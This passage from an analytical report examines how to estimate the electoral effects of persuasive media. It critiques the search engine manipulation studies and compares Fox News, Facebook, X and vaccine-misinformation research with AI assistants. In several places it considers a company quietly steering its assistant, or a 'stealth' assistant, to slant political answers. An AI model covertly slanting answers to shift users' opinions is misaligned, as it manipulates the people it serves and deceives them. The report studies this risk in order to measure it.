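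Zweig's criticism matters more for the Indian experiment, which is the closest of the five to a real election.

| Candidate favored by the results | Supporters before | Supporters after | Increase relative to earlier support | Increase as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi (709 people) | 115 | 144 | 25% | 4.1% |
| Kejriwal (688 people) | 183 | 199 | 9% | 2.3% |
| Modi (753 people) | 430 | 462 | 7% | 4.2% |
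| All three groups (2,150 people) | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

Gandhi and Modi gained almost the same share of their groups, but Gandhi's relative increase was more than three times as large because he started with fewer supporters. The overall VMP of 10.6% corresponds to a gain of 3.6% of all participants, which Zweig rounds to 3%. She also shows that VMP can exceed 100% in a three-way race, so it can't be the share of voters persuaded. If each candidate starts with 200 supporters in every group of 600, and the favored one ends with 420, VMP is 110%.

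### The formula for a winning margin

Epstein and Robertson used VMP to estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP,

where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and VMP is 25%. The result is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, so a search engine could decide any election with an expected margin of up to 2%.

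We can check the formula with 1,000 voters. Suppose 800 are online and 80 of those are undecided, with 40 leaning toward each candidate. A VMP of 25% raises the favored candidate's supporters among them from 40 to 50 and lowers the opponent's to 30. The gap is then 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate, which matches the formula. But only ten people changed sides, which is 12.5% of the undecided voters and 1% of all voters.

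The paper nevertheless describes VMP in this formula as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig objects that VMP adds two manipulations in opposite directions, while a real manipulator would favor only one candidate. She is right about the description, but the formula still gives the correct margin in this case. Each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two votes, and VMP is already twice the share who switch.

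The two factors of two cancel only when undecided voters start evenly split between two candidates. If a share p of them already leans toward the favored candidate, the margin changes by

2 × p × i × u × VMP.

When three candidates start with equal support, p is one third. The margin over the closest rival then changes by two thirds of what the original formula predicts if all the new supporters come from that rival, and by half of what it predicts if they come equally from both rivals.

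Epstein and Robertson adjust for three-way races by saying that W will be between 75% and 100% of its two-way value. That range is correct if the same share of voters switches in both kinds of race, but too high if VMP is the same in both, because a given VMP represents fewer people in a three-way race. In the Indian data, the favored candidate's margin over each rival grew by 2.2 to 7.2 percentage points, and by 5.3 on average. The formula would give 10.6 points for a group made up entirely of undecided voters with internet access, about twice the observed average.

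The formula's inputs are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It uses internet access (i) for the reach term in this report's working equation, but people with internet access do not necessarily search for information about candidates. The formula has no term for how slanted the results are, so it assumes the extreme ordering used in the experiments. It also assumes that the effect lasts until election day and that other messages do not offset it. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary. They speculate that hundreds or thousands of slanted searches would make it stable and stronger, but their experiments did not test this.

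### Where the 20% and 80% figures come from

According to the paper's summary, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". For the Indian election, this figure depends on leaving out 56 people who supported the favored candidate before the search but not after it. Excluding them lowers the number of supporters before the search from 728 to 672 and leaves the number afterwards at 805, so vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in supporters, rises from 10.6% to 19.8%.

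Epstein and Robertson justify this by arguing that a search engine could personalize its results and avoid showing slanted rankings to people who would react against them. But the researchers identified these people from answers they gave after searching, which a company would not have in advance. Removing them also creates an effect when there is none. Suppose 500 people support each candidate and, for no particular reason, 50 on each side change their minds. VMP is zero, but if we drop the 50 who left the favored candidate, his support appears to rise from 450 to 500, and VMP becomes 11%.

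The 80% figure comes from a subgroup of Americans in the online experiment who described themselves as moderate Republicans and were choosing between the two Australian candidates. Zweig mistakenly traces it to the Indian experiment. The paper does not give the size of this group, which Zweig notes as a problem, but we can infer it from the published 95% confidence interval. The interval, 62.5% to 97.5%, has the width expected for 16 new supporters on top of 20 existing ones. The highest figure in India, 72.7% for unemployed men from Kerala, fits 8 new supporters on top of 11 existing ones.

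Epstein and Robertson examined many overlapping groups, and small groups produce extreme results by chance. Female conservatives in India, for example, had a VMP of −11.8%. The researchers describe their groups as somewhat arbitrary, and argue that a manipulator would want to know which voters are most vulnerable. Their argument justifies testing the promising groups again in a new sample, but not using the highest number in a forecast.

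People often dropped these qualifications when they repeated the figures. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, still says the 2015 study showed that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". This wording treats VMP as a share of voters and a subgroup's result as the top of a general range.

Another claim changed in a similar way. The 2015 paper noted that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%, so search rankings could conceivably affect a substantial number of them. Three years later, in the essay *Taming Big Tech*, Epstein (2018) estimated that Google was determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. But a search engine changes the outcome of a close election only if its results are slanted strongly enough, and toward the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

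### The monitoring project of 2016

Experiments with a simulated search engine cannot show what Google's users see, so Epstein's team recruited 95 people in 24 American states to install a browser extension before the 2016 presidential election. Twenty-one of them called themselves undecided. When a participant searched for one of several hundred election-related terms, the extension saved the first page of results and the web pages it linked to. The team collected 13,207 searches and 98,044 web pages between May and November. Online workers then rated how much each page favored Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump.

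According to Epstein, the results favored Clinton for most of the period, and the slant was more than twice as large on Google as on Yahoo. He wrote that the slant was "enough, perhaps, to have shifted more than two million votes to her".

The more specific figure of 2.6 million came from a prediction rather than from this monitoring, according to the project's 2017 report, which Lucas (2019) quotes in *4 Things to Know About Trump's New Voter Fraud Claim*. The prediction was made in articles that began appearing in February 2016, before the first monitoring data arrived on May 19. The project could show whether search results favored Clinton, but it did not measure whether any such bias changed votes.

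Epstein later gave a range of 2.6 to 10.4 million votes. According to Kruzel (2019), in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, he did not answer when the fact-checking site PolitiFact asked for the formula and assumptions behind it. Both ends of the range match the example in the 2015 paper. With 130 million voters, roughly the turnout in 2012, a 2% margin is 2.6 million votes, and raising VMP from 25% to 100% gives 10.4 million.

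If this is how Epstein calculated the range, its numbers are changes in the winning margin. The lower end would require 1.3 million people to switch sides. The upper end would require all 5.2 million undecided voters with internet access who leaned toward Trump to switch to Clinton. In a tweet reproduced in AIBRT's *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019* (2019), Epstein instead wrote that the bias was enough to convince between 2.6 and 10.4 million undecided voters to vote for Clinton. In the example, 10.4 million is the total number of undecided voters online, including those who already preferred her.

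Epstein presented the range to a Senate subcommittee in July 2019 and called 2.6 million "a rock-bottom minimum". On August 19, Trump tweeted that Google had "manipulated from 2.6 million to 16 million votes" for Clinton. Clinton replied that the study had been debunked and was based on 21 undecided voters.

### Objections and replies

Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford Law School, told Kruzel that the researchers had not defined a biased page of results and had simply asked online workers for their opinion. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said the report did not contain enough information to judge how it estimated votes from searches. PolitiFact rated Trump's claim false. Google said it had "never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment".

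Critics also questioned how the team handled Gmail users. Epstein had recruited only a few of them because he worried that Google could identify them as part of the project. Their Google results were almost unbiased, with about one sixth of the slant that other users saw. The team left them out of its main analysis and suggested that Google might have recognized them and deliberately sent them neutral results.

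The data cannot rule this out, but there are simpler explanations. There were only a few Gmail users, and they may have searched for different things. The exclusion matters for any national estimate because most people who answered the project's recruitment ads used Gmail. If ordinary Gmail users also saw nearly neutral results, the average voter saw much less slant than the people in the main analysis.

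Epstein rejected parts of both politicians' tweets, saying that he had never claimed Google deliberately manipulated the election and that his upper limit was 10.4 million votes, not 16 million. He added that intent did not matter, since slanted results would shift votes whether or not Google meant them to. This is a fair point about the size of an effect, but intent matters a great deal for an accusation of manipulation. Epstein himself stated the claim more strongly in his 2023 testimony, telling senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton "using subliminal techniques" he had been studying. He also predicted that Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024 if nobody monitored it.

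Epstein replied to Clinton by citing the thousands of searches in the project. He told Lucas that the odds of the slant being due to chance were less than one in a thousand, and that more participants would have improved the finding only marginally. But even thousands of searches are weak evidence about other voters if the 95 people who made them were unusual. The project had recruited them through Facebook advertisements, all of them used Firefox, and few used Gmail. The low odds of a chance result also show only that the average slant in these searches was probably not zero, not how many votes it moved.

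The project's findings suggest that the estimate should be reduced further. Epstein reported that results favoring Clinton were especially common among people who had already decided how to vote. The formula counts only undecided voters, so using the average slant would overstate the slant in the results they saw.

His account of the other search engines also changed. In his 2018 essay, he wrote that Yahoo's results also favored Clinton, though less than half as much as Google's, and that the team had discarded its Bing data because all of it came from Gmail users. In 2019 he wrote that the bias was absent on Bing and Yahoo.

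Epstein made a similar estimate for the 2018 congressional elections. The Los Angeles Times article *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* reported that he had tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three California districts, and projected that Google's results had persuaded 35,455 people to vote for a Democrat. Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and politics at UCLA, questioned how many undecided voters use Google to help them decide. Without a good estimate of that number, the projection cannot be accurate to a single voter.

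### Rankings do change preferences in experiments

The doubts about the 2016 estimate do not undermine the original finding. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. This and two related experiments had a total of 3,600 participants in 39 countries. VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment. If participants started evenly split, about a fifth of them switched.

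The researchers also tested ways to reduce the effect. A banner warning that the ranking favored one candidate lowered VMP to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result lowered it to 13.8%. Alternating between results that favored each candidate eliminated the effect. The banner and labels together reduced persuasion by about two thirds, somewhat more than most of the chatbot warnings described earlier. Like the most effective chatbot warnings, they specified what was slanted and in which direction.

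In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), Epstein's group extended the experiments beyond elections and reported that biased rankings also shifted undecided people's opinions on non-political topics. The group's papers cite more than a dozen studies as full or partial replications. Many of these are the group's own and use similar simulations, so they are stronger evidence that the procedure works than that it has the same effect in ordinary use.

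All these experiments ask participants to research a particular choice and then give them unusually slanted results. In the British experiment, the two slanted rankings each favored their candidate by about 2.8 points on a scale from -5 to 5. Applying the same VMP to a real search engine assumes that its results are equally slanted. A national estimate would require data on how VMP changes when the slant is weaker, but the monitoring project could have measured only the slant itself.

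### Whether real search results were slanted

Audits of Google have found smaller slants than the experiments used. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of the 2020 American elections, summarizes earlier audits. Some found a modest lean to the left in Google's results, and many found that a few news sources dominate. In the same summary, the study concludes that fears of search engines trapping people in like-minded news are overstated, and that search engines can lead people to use more varied sources.

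These findings depend on what researchers count as bias. Stanford News describes an audit that gave each news source a partisan score based on who had shared its articles on Twitter. Epstein's project had people rate whether each web page favored a candidate. An article from a left-leaning newspaper can criticize a Democrat, so the two methods may disagree about the same search results.

Search results can also be slanted because the articles being ranked are. If most newspapers write more favorably about one candidate, an even-handed selection of their articles will favor that candidate too. TheBlaze, a conservative news site, noted in its report on the 2016 project that the researchers had not investigated the cause, and thought the media's own slant was the more probable explanation. In the 2018 project, mainstream newspapers dominated Google's results, while Yahoo and Bing more often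 showed sites such as Breitbart. Epstein argued that Breitbart should be more prominent because of its large readership. Safiya Noble, another UCLA professor, objected to having search engines balance professional newsrooms with what she called disinformation sites. They disagree about what a neutral ranking would look like, and counting search results cannot settle that question.

Robertson, the co-author of the original experiments, later led a study that recorded what people saw and clicked on during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The results, published in *Nature* in 2023, showed that people chose to engage with more partisan news than Google Search showed them. This makes it harder to attribute the partisan news a voter reads to the search engine. Ranking could still have an effect, since people can also be influenced by results they did not go looking for.

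### Whether votes moved

The experiments recorded how people said they would vote minutes after a search, and the monitoring project recorded what people saw. Neither measured a change in votes cast. At the 2019 hearing, Epstein said he knew how many votes had shifted because he had conducted dozens of controlled experiments. Those experiments could support an estimate of how many votes might shift under stated assumptions, but they could not show how many had shifted in the election.

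Measuring the effect directly would require comparing voters who saw different rankings for reasons unrelated to their politics. A search company could randomly vary the order of its search results about an election across areas and compare the vote counts, but this could change the election's outcome. Researchers could more safely pay volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders their search results for several weeks, then ask them how they voted. This would also show how often the volunteers search for candidates unprompted, which the formula leaves out.

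### Direct answers and repeated exposure

Epstein's group has also studied systems that give one answer instead of a list, which are closer to AI assistants. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), 421 people used a slanted search engine with or without an answer box above the results. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the box clicked on 3.4 results on average, compared with 4.3 for those without it. The box seems to have replaced some of their reading without making the search engine much more persuasive.

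In the group without a box, the ranking helped its candidate almost entirely by making the opponent look worse. People's overall impression of the favored candidate fell only slightly, from 7.1 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale, while their impression of the other candidate fell from 7.1 to 4.4.

In a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, one slanted answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, and six produced 65.8%. The share of people who suspected bias also rose, from 4.9% to 40.7%. Repetition made the slant much easier to notice, and a stealth assistant that pushed its slant more forcefully might have the same problem.

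Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, tested repeated exposure to slanted content in three experiments with 1,488 people in total. They argue that their earlier studies may have underestimated the effect of slanted content because people see it more than once in ordinary life. In the search experiment, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. Simulated tweets and voice answers had much larger effects.

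| Platform simulated | VMP after one exposure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

On every platform, the second exposure added less than the first and the third added less than the second. The researchers had speculated that the effect was additive, but VMP stayed below the 43% it would have reached after three searches if each had added as much as the first. These results fit the evidence for diminishing returns from repeated persuasion better than the idea that hundreds of searches would make the effect many times larger.

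The search experiment was small, with 88 people in each group. The reported percentages fit an initial 84 supporters and gains of 12, 17 and 19, so the difference between one search and three would be seven people out of 176. The researchers had not preregistered their methods, and they had recruited these participants in May 2016, nine years before publication. There were also no weeks between searches for the effects to fade, as they usually do.

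The search experiment is still informative about a real election, because participants chose between Trump and Clinton, whom they knew well. A VMP of 14.3% means about 7% of participants switched after one search, far fewer than when the candidates were unfamiliar Australians. As with chatbots, the effect was smaller when people already had opinions.

Epstein and colleagues also mention, without naming Zweig, an author who criticized VMP in an article that was not peer reviewed. They respond that the experiments might underestimate the real-world effect. That could be true, but it does not answer the objection that VMP is not the share of voters who change their minds.

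### How a forecast about AI could repeat these errors

The AI experiments can be misread in much the same way as VMP. A forecaster who took Lin and colleagues' gap between opposing AIs as the effect of one AI would double T, just as reading VMP as a share of voters doubles the number persuaded. Relative increases can also make an effect seem larger than it is. If a chatbot raises support for a policy from 10% to 15%, a headline could truthfully report a 50% increase, although only one person in twenty became a supporter.

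Treating everyone who has access to a chatbot as exposed would cause a larger error. With 10% of voters undecided and a VMP of 25%, the win-margin formula gives 1.25% if i is 50%, the share of American adults who use chatbots, and 0.2% if i is 8%, the share who were using them for election information. Even 0.2% is still too high for an assistant that slants only some of its answers.

Selecting favorable results can be just as misleading. The highest estimate in the *Science* experiments, 26.1 scale points, applied only to people who initially disagreed, so a forecast cannot apply it to a whole population. A forecaster might also assume that a company would use personal data to avoid anyone likely to react badly. To justify this, someone would have to predict who would react badly before the conversation and test the prediction on new participants.

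Audits of chatbots can also be mistaken for measurements of persuasion. The New York Times's audit of Grok showed that the chatbot's answers had changed, but not how much they changed anyone's opinion. Multiplying the number of Grok's users by the effect of a chatbot told to persuade would assume that a slanted answer changes opinion as much as a whole persuasive conversation.

Finally, a forecast of what a company could do may become a claim about what it did. An estimate of how many votes OpenAI could change by steering ChatGPT has to include assumptions about how strongly the company would steer it, on which questions and for how long. Evidence that ChatGPT's answers lean one way would not confirm the estimate unless the lean matched those assumptions. Even then, finding out whether votes had changed would require comparing people who received different answers.

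## Population effects measured for earlier media

The working equation multiplies five uncertain factors, so a forecaster who overestimates each by 50% gets a result more than seven times too large. Comparing the forecast with effects already measured for television channels and social media can catch such a mistake. People encountered those media in ordinary life, so the measured effects already include limited reach, inattention, repetition, fading and at least some of opponents' replies.

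An earlier medium is a useful comparison only if it resembles AI assistants in the ways that matter for persuasion, including how many people it reached, whether it consistently favored one side, how many years people used it and how much they trusted it. Fox News, an American cable channel, has leaned conservative for almost three decades, and researchers could measure its effect on voting because of the unusual way it spread across the country.

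### Fox News in some towns and not others

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996. Cable companies had room for only a limited number of channels and each negotiated separately, so neighboring towns often got Fox News in different years. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used these differences to study voting in 9,256 towns, about 20% of which had the channel on cable by November 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in otherwise similar towns without the channel. The Republican vote share in the two groups had not diverged between 1988 and 1996, before Fox News could have had any effect.

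About 35% of households could get the channel in 2000, so the researchers estimated that it changed the national vote by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. This small effect probably decided the 2000 election because the result was so close.

To find the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan used nearly the same division that gives the effect among the reached. They estimated that having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents who had watched it in the past week by 8.6 to 12.7 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. With the larger figure, the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel convinced to vote Republican was

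1.024 × 0.42 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 3.4%,

where 0.42 is the effect on the vote share in percentage points and 1.024 adjusts for turnout and for viewers who already voted Republican. The other set of controls gives 8.3%. If only people who watched for at least half an hour a week count as viewers, the estimates rise to 12% and 28%, because the same change in votes is divided among fewer people. A forecaster who combined the 28% with the larger audience would overestimate the effect on the population more than threefold. The same error is possible with AI if the effect comes from people who had long political conversations and the reach figure includes everyone who ever asked a political question.

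The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competing sources weakened it. It did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, although viewers had plenty of time to notice the channel's slant and discount what they heard.

These estimates are less secure than those from a randomized experiment. An earlier draft of DellaVigna and Kaplan's paper had found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable in fact had it. Correcting the data reduced the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look too small, so correcting them would normally raise the estimate. The errors may therefore not have been random.

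By the mid-2000s nearly every cable system carried Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu used another source of variation, the channel's number in the local lineup. People watch a channel more when it is at position 25 than at position 65. The position did not predict how an area had voted before Fox News existed or how much local satellite subscribers watched the channel. It should have predicted satellite viewing if cable companies had given Fox News better positions in places where people liked it. A typical difference in position added 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of the position.

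Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose news channels and how those channels change their views. According to the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the growing effect to a larger audience and a more conservative slant. The 2000 figure is close to the estimates from the channel's arrival. The later figures deserve much less confidence, because they observed the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing and relied on the model to predict the effect of removing the whole channel.

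Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, extended the analysis of channel positions to 2020 and found that an increase of 0.05 rating points in Fox News viewing raised Republican vote shares by at least 0.5 percentage points in recent elections for president, Congress and governor. A rating point usually means 1% of households watching at any given moment, so 0.05 points is about five minutes per household per week. At Martin and Yurukoglu's rate, five more minutes a week would add 0.6 percentage points. The two estimates are close, but both assume that channel positions are unrelated to local politics.

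### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In 2020 Broockman and Kalla ran an experiment that changed which news channel people watched. Using data from internet-connected televisions, they found households that watched a lot of Fox News and almost no CNN, which covered President Trump much more critically. They randomly chose some of these households and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September. To earn the money, participants had to pass quizzes about the programs, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. Broockman and Kalla described the experiment in an interview with Picot for *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

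The roughly 800 participants said they normally watched 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92% were Republicans, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022). The researchers paid some of them to watch CNN, and this group watched nearly six hours of it a week, or about 24 hours in total. Three days after the payments ended, the paid group was 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail (Yale Alumni Magazine). Their rating of Trump on a 0 to 100 scale fell by about 3 points. The researchers found no effect on how people voted, but the sample was too small to detect a change of the size found in the cable studies.

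Twenty-four hours of television moved opinion of a familiar president by about 3 scale points, while one AI conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion on an average British policy issue by more than 9 points. The difference is probably due more to the subject than to the medium, since each AI in the Harris-Trump experiment moved preferences by only about 1.4 points.

The participants also disliked CNN at the start, and Broockman and Kalla had thought the participants might reject everything it reported. People evidently do not need to trust a source to be persuaded by it, at least when it mostly supplies facts they have not heard. Most participants went back to Fox News afterwards, and many of the effects seem to have disappeared, although Kalla called the later data inconclusive.

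### Leaving Facebook and changing the feed

Social media allow larger experiments because researchers can change one person's account without affecting anyone else's. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to do so for one week.

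Leaving Facebook made people less likely to post about politics or sign petitions online, and less aware of recent news. Neither platform had a significant effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Leaving Facebook had a larger estimated effect on vote choice. It lowered the average by 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.046) on a scale where a vote for Trump counts as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. That is equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden.

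After adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, this result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance the researchers had set in advance. It is also larger than the other answers would suggest. Opinion of Trump fell by only 0.013 SD, which would normally go with a change in votes less than a third as large. The true effect could therefore be near zero, or large enough to matter in a close state.

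The effects were small partly because people who left Facebook still heard about politics. They reported getting political information about 25 times a week, compared with 26 in the control group. The experiment compared Facebook with whatever replaced it, and for many people the two were politically similar.

Other experiments in the same collaboration changed what users saw without removing them from the platform. One replaced Meta's algorithmic feed, in which software selects and orders posts, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Others removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources (Tech Policy Press). None detected an effect on political attitudes.

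Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. After seven weeks, 4,965 people answered the final survey. About a quarter of them had already been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

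Turning the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, users for whom it was turned on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty did not change. Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions.

The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. Users who later switch to a chronological feed still see posts from accounts they follow, which may be why turning the algorithm off changed so little. If Facebook works similarly, the earlier experiments could have found no effect even though the algorithm had already influenced people's views. Taking a slanted AI assistant away from long-term users might likewise reveal little about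 how it had affected them.

The estimated effect of turning the algorithm on comes from only 1,206 people, who had chosen the chronological feed over the default and may react differently from other users. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects are small by the usual conventions but emerged after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. The evidence on repeated conversations suggests that the effect may not keep growing at the same rate.

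The stealth experiment with AI lasted about as long and found an effect of 0.034 SD, less than a third of the effect measured on X. Both figures are effects of being assigned to the treatment, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly.

### Multiplying persuasion by exposure

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) extrapolates from survey experiments to a population, as a forecast about AI would. It examines which stories did most to discourage Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. In experiments with 18,725 people, the researchers measured how 130 vaccine headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used online raters and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021. The best predictor of a harmful effect was how strongly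 a story implied that vaccines were a health risk (VaccineNation).

Multiplying each link's effect by its number of views, and adding up the results, gives the effect on the average user:

change in average intention = Σ (views × effect of one view) ÷ number of users.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 for each of the 233 million American Facebook users. In the experiments, seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points, so the effect on the average user should be about 0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 points. The published estimate, which uses a separate prediction for each link, is 0.05 points.

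The estimate for unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines is 2.28 percentage points, 46 times the estimate for flagged stories. Many of these unflagged stories came from mainstream news outlets, and Facebook users viewed them hundreds of millions of times (ScienceAlert). One was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. More than 50 million people saw it, about six times the combined views of all the flagged links.

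The unflagged stories were less persuasive per view, according to MIT Sloan's (2024) account of the research, but they were seen so much more widely that their total effect was larger. If they had 500 million views, for example, each view would have to lower intentions by only about 1.1 points to produce that total.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The calculation treats a headline in a feed as equivalent to one read in a survey, which means setting S to one in the working equation. It adds up repeated views as if the tenth story about a vaccine death had the same effect as the first. It also extends results from 130 headlines to thousands of links, and leaves out opposing messages and the fading of effects over time.

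These assumptions affect the estimated size of the effect more than the comparison between flagged and unflagged stories. If seeing a story on Facebook had only a tenth of the effect it had in the survey, the estimate would fall from 2.28 points to 0.23, but unflagged stories would still have 46 times the effect of flagged ones. The ratio would change only if the reduction differed between the two kinds of story. Diminishing returns might cause such a difference, since users were much more likely to see several unflagged stories than several flagged ones, but they would have to be extreme to reverse a 46-fold gap.

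In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged stories. This estimate depends on every assumption above and on how many people act on their stated intentions. It is much less certain than the finding about which content mattered more.

A similar calculation for AI could show whether ordinary answers with a slight slant move average opinion more than rare conversations with a persuasive chatbot. Suppose slightly slanted answers reached 40% of adults and moved each by 0.1 scale points, while persuasive conversations reached 0.3% and moved each by 10 points. The slanted answers would move average opinion by 0.04 points and the conversations by 0.03. Researchers have measured the effect of persuasive conversations many times, but nobody has measured that of a slight slant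 in ordinary answers.

### Effects that pass between people

When researchers pay a person to leave Facebook, that person's friends, local newspaper and member of Congress still use it. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing many users, or the whole platform, could have different effects by changing where people get information and what the media cover. The CNN experiment and the survey experiments on AI have the same limitation.

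A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a medium would change average opinion by d if nobody influenced anyone else, and that people also move by a fraction k of the average change around them. The total change A is then

A = d + k × A, so A = d ÷ (1 − k).

The total is 1.25 times the direct effect if k is 0.2, and twice the direct effect if k is 0.5. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only d, because the people around them have not changed. The fraction k could also be negative if people react against what their neighbors say, in which case the experiment would overestimate the total.

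Comparing towns captures some of the influence that passes between people, because a resident who never watches Fox News can still hear its arguments from neighbors who do. Fox News also influences people through institutions. Widmer, Galletta and Ash (2022) found that it affected the slant of local newspapers, which reach people who do not watch the channel. Markus Prior, commenting on a book by Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues about the channel's effect on candidates for the House of Representatives, said that Fox News may sometimes affect politics because lawmakers believe it does.

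Even town comparisons miss effects that reach every town. If Fox News changed the Republican Party's national platform, voters would have seen the new platform whether or not their town had the channel, so comparing towns would not show the platform's effect. Researchers also have to assume that cable companies' decisions were unrelated to political trends, whereas random assignment made the groups in the Facebook experiment comparable by design. None of the studies of Fox News, Facebook or X described above combines random assignment with a direct measurement of the effect on a whole country's opinions or votes.

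### Whether AI assistants belong with these cases

The table compares AI assistants with Fox News and X, the two media with the clearest slant.

| | Fox News | X's algorithmic feed | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 17% of Americans watched in a given week in 2000 | The default for X users | About half of American adults |
| Political share | A news channel with heavy political coverage | About half of posts | About 6% of American conversations with Claude |
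| Direction | Conservative throughout | Promoted conservative posts in 2023 | No constant side unless a company steers it |
| In use since | 1996 | 2016 | Late 2022 for ChatGPT |

Some differences from earlier media suggest that AI could have larger effects. A single company can reach more people, since 44% of American adults use ChatGPT. Its users also have more varied politics than the audience of a partisan channel, so more of them could move toward either side. An assistant can answer a person's particular objections, which television cannot. In the *Science* experiments, however, a conversation had only about one and a half times the effect of a written message, so interactivity alone does not justify forecasting effects many times larger than those of earlier media.

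The effect of trust is harder to judge. People rely on assistants for work and health questions, which may make them more willing to accept a political answer. But many chatbot users expect inaccurate information, and the Fox News viewers who learned from CNN show that people can be persuaded by a source they distrust.

The amount of political content is a strong reason to expect smaller effects from assistants. About one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, according to PoliSciData. Someone who has 30 conversations a month with an assistant, 0.5% of them about elections, discusses an election with it about once every six or seven months. In that time, one of those television viewers would see more than 50 hours of partisan programming.

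AI assistants also lack a constant message, which matters at least as much. Fox News consistently leaned the same way, while an assistant that nobody has steered may lean left on one question and right on another, and its next version may answer both differently. Users can also ask it for the opposing case. Much of its influence could cancel out across issues and people, unless most models share the same slant.

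An unsteered assistant is therefore not comparable to Fox News, and the cable studies are probably too high a starting point for estimating its effect on elections. An assistant that a company steered toward one party for years would be a much closer match, especially if it raised politics often. X's feed may be the best comparison for a provider that changes its product quietly, because people use X for many purposes and one company controls what the feed promotes. However, X users see far more politics than assistant users do.

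If a company steered its assistant, the effect could be harder to measure than that of Fox News. Cable companies added Fox News town by town, so researchers could compare towns with and without it, but a new version of an assistant can reach every user in the country on the same day.

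## A worked forecast with its uncertainty

Nobody has measured the effect of an AI assistant on a whole population, so a forecaster has to build an estimate from experiments. Filling in all five factors of the working equation from separate sources is risky, because most studies already combine several of them. It is safer to start from one study and add only what it leaves out:

1. Fix the question, including the population, the opinion or action, the date and the alternative. For example, how much higher will support for a basic income be among American adults on November 1, 2028, than if the company had left its assistant alone?
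2. Choose the route of influence: a provider steering its own assistant, an outside campaign with its own chatbot, or an unintended slant in ordinary answers.
3. Pick the study closest to that route, even if another study is larger.
4. Work out which factors the study's result already includes, and supply only the others.
5. Give every input a range and combine the ranges.
6. Compare the result with the measured effects of earlier media, and explain any large difference.
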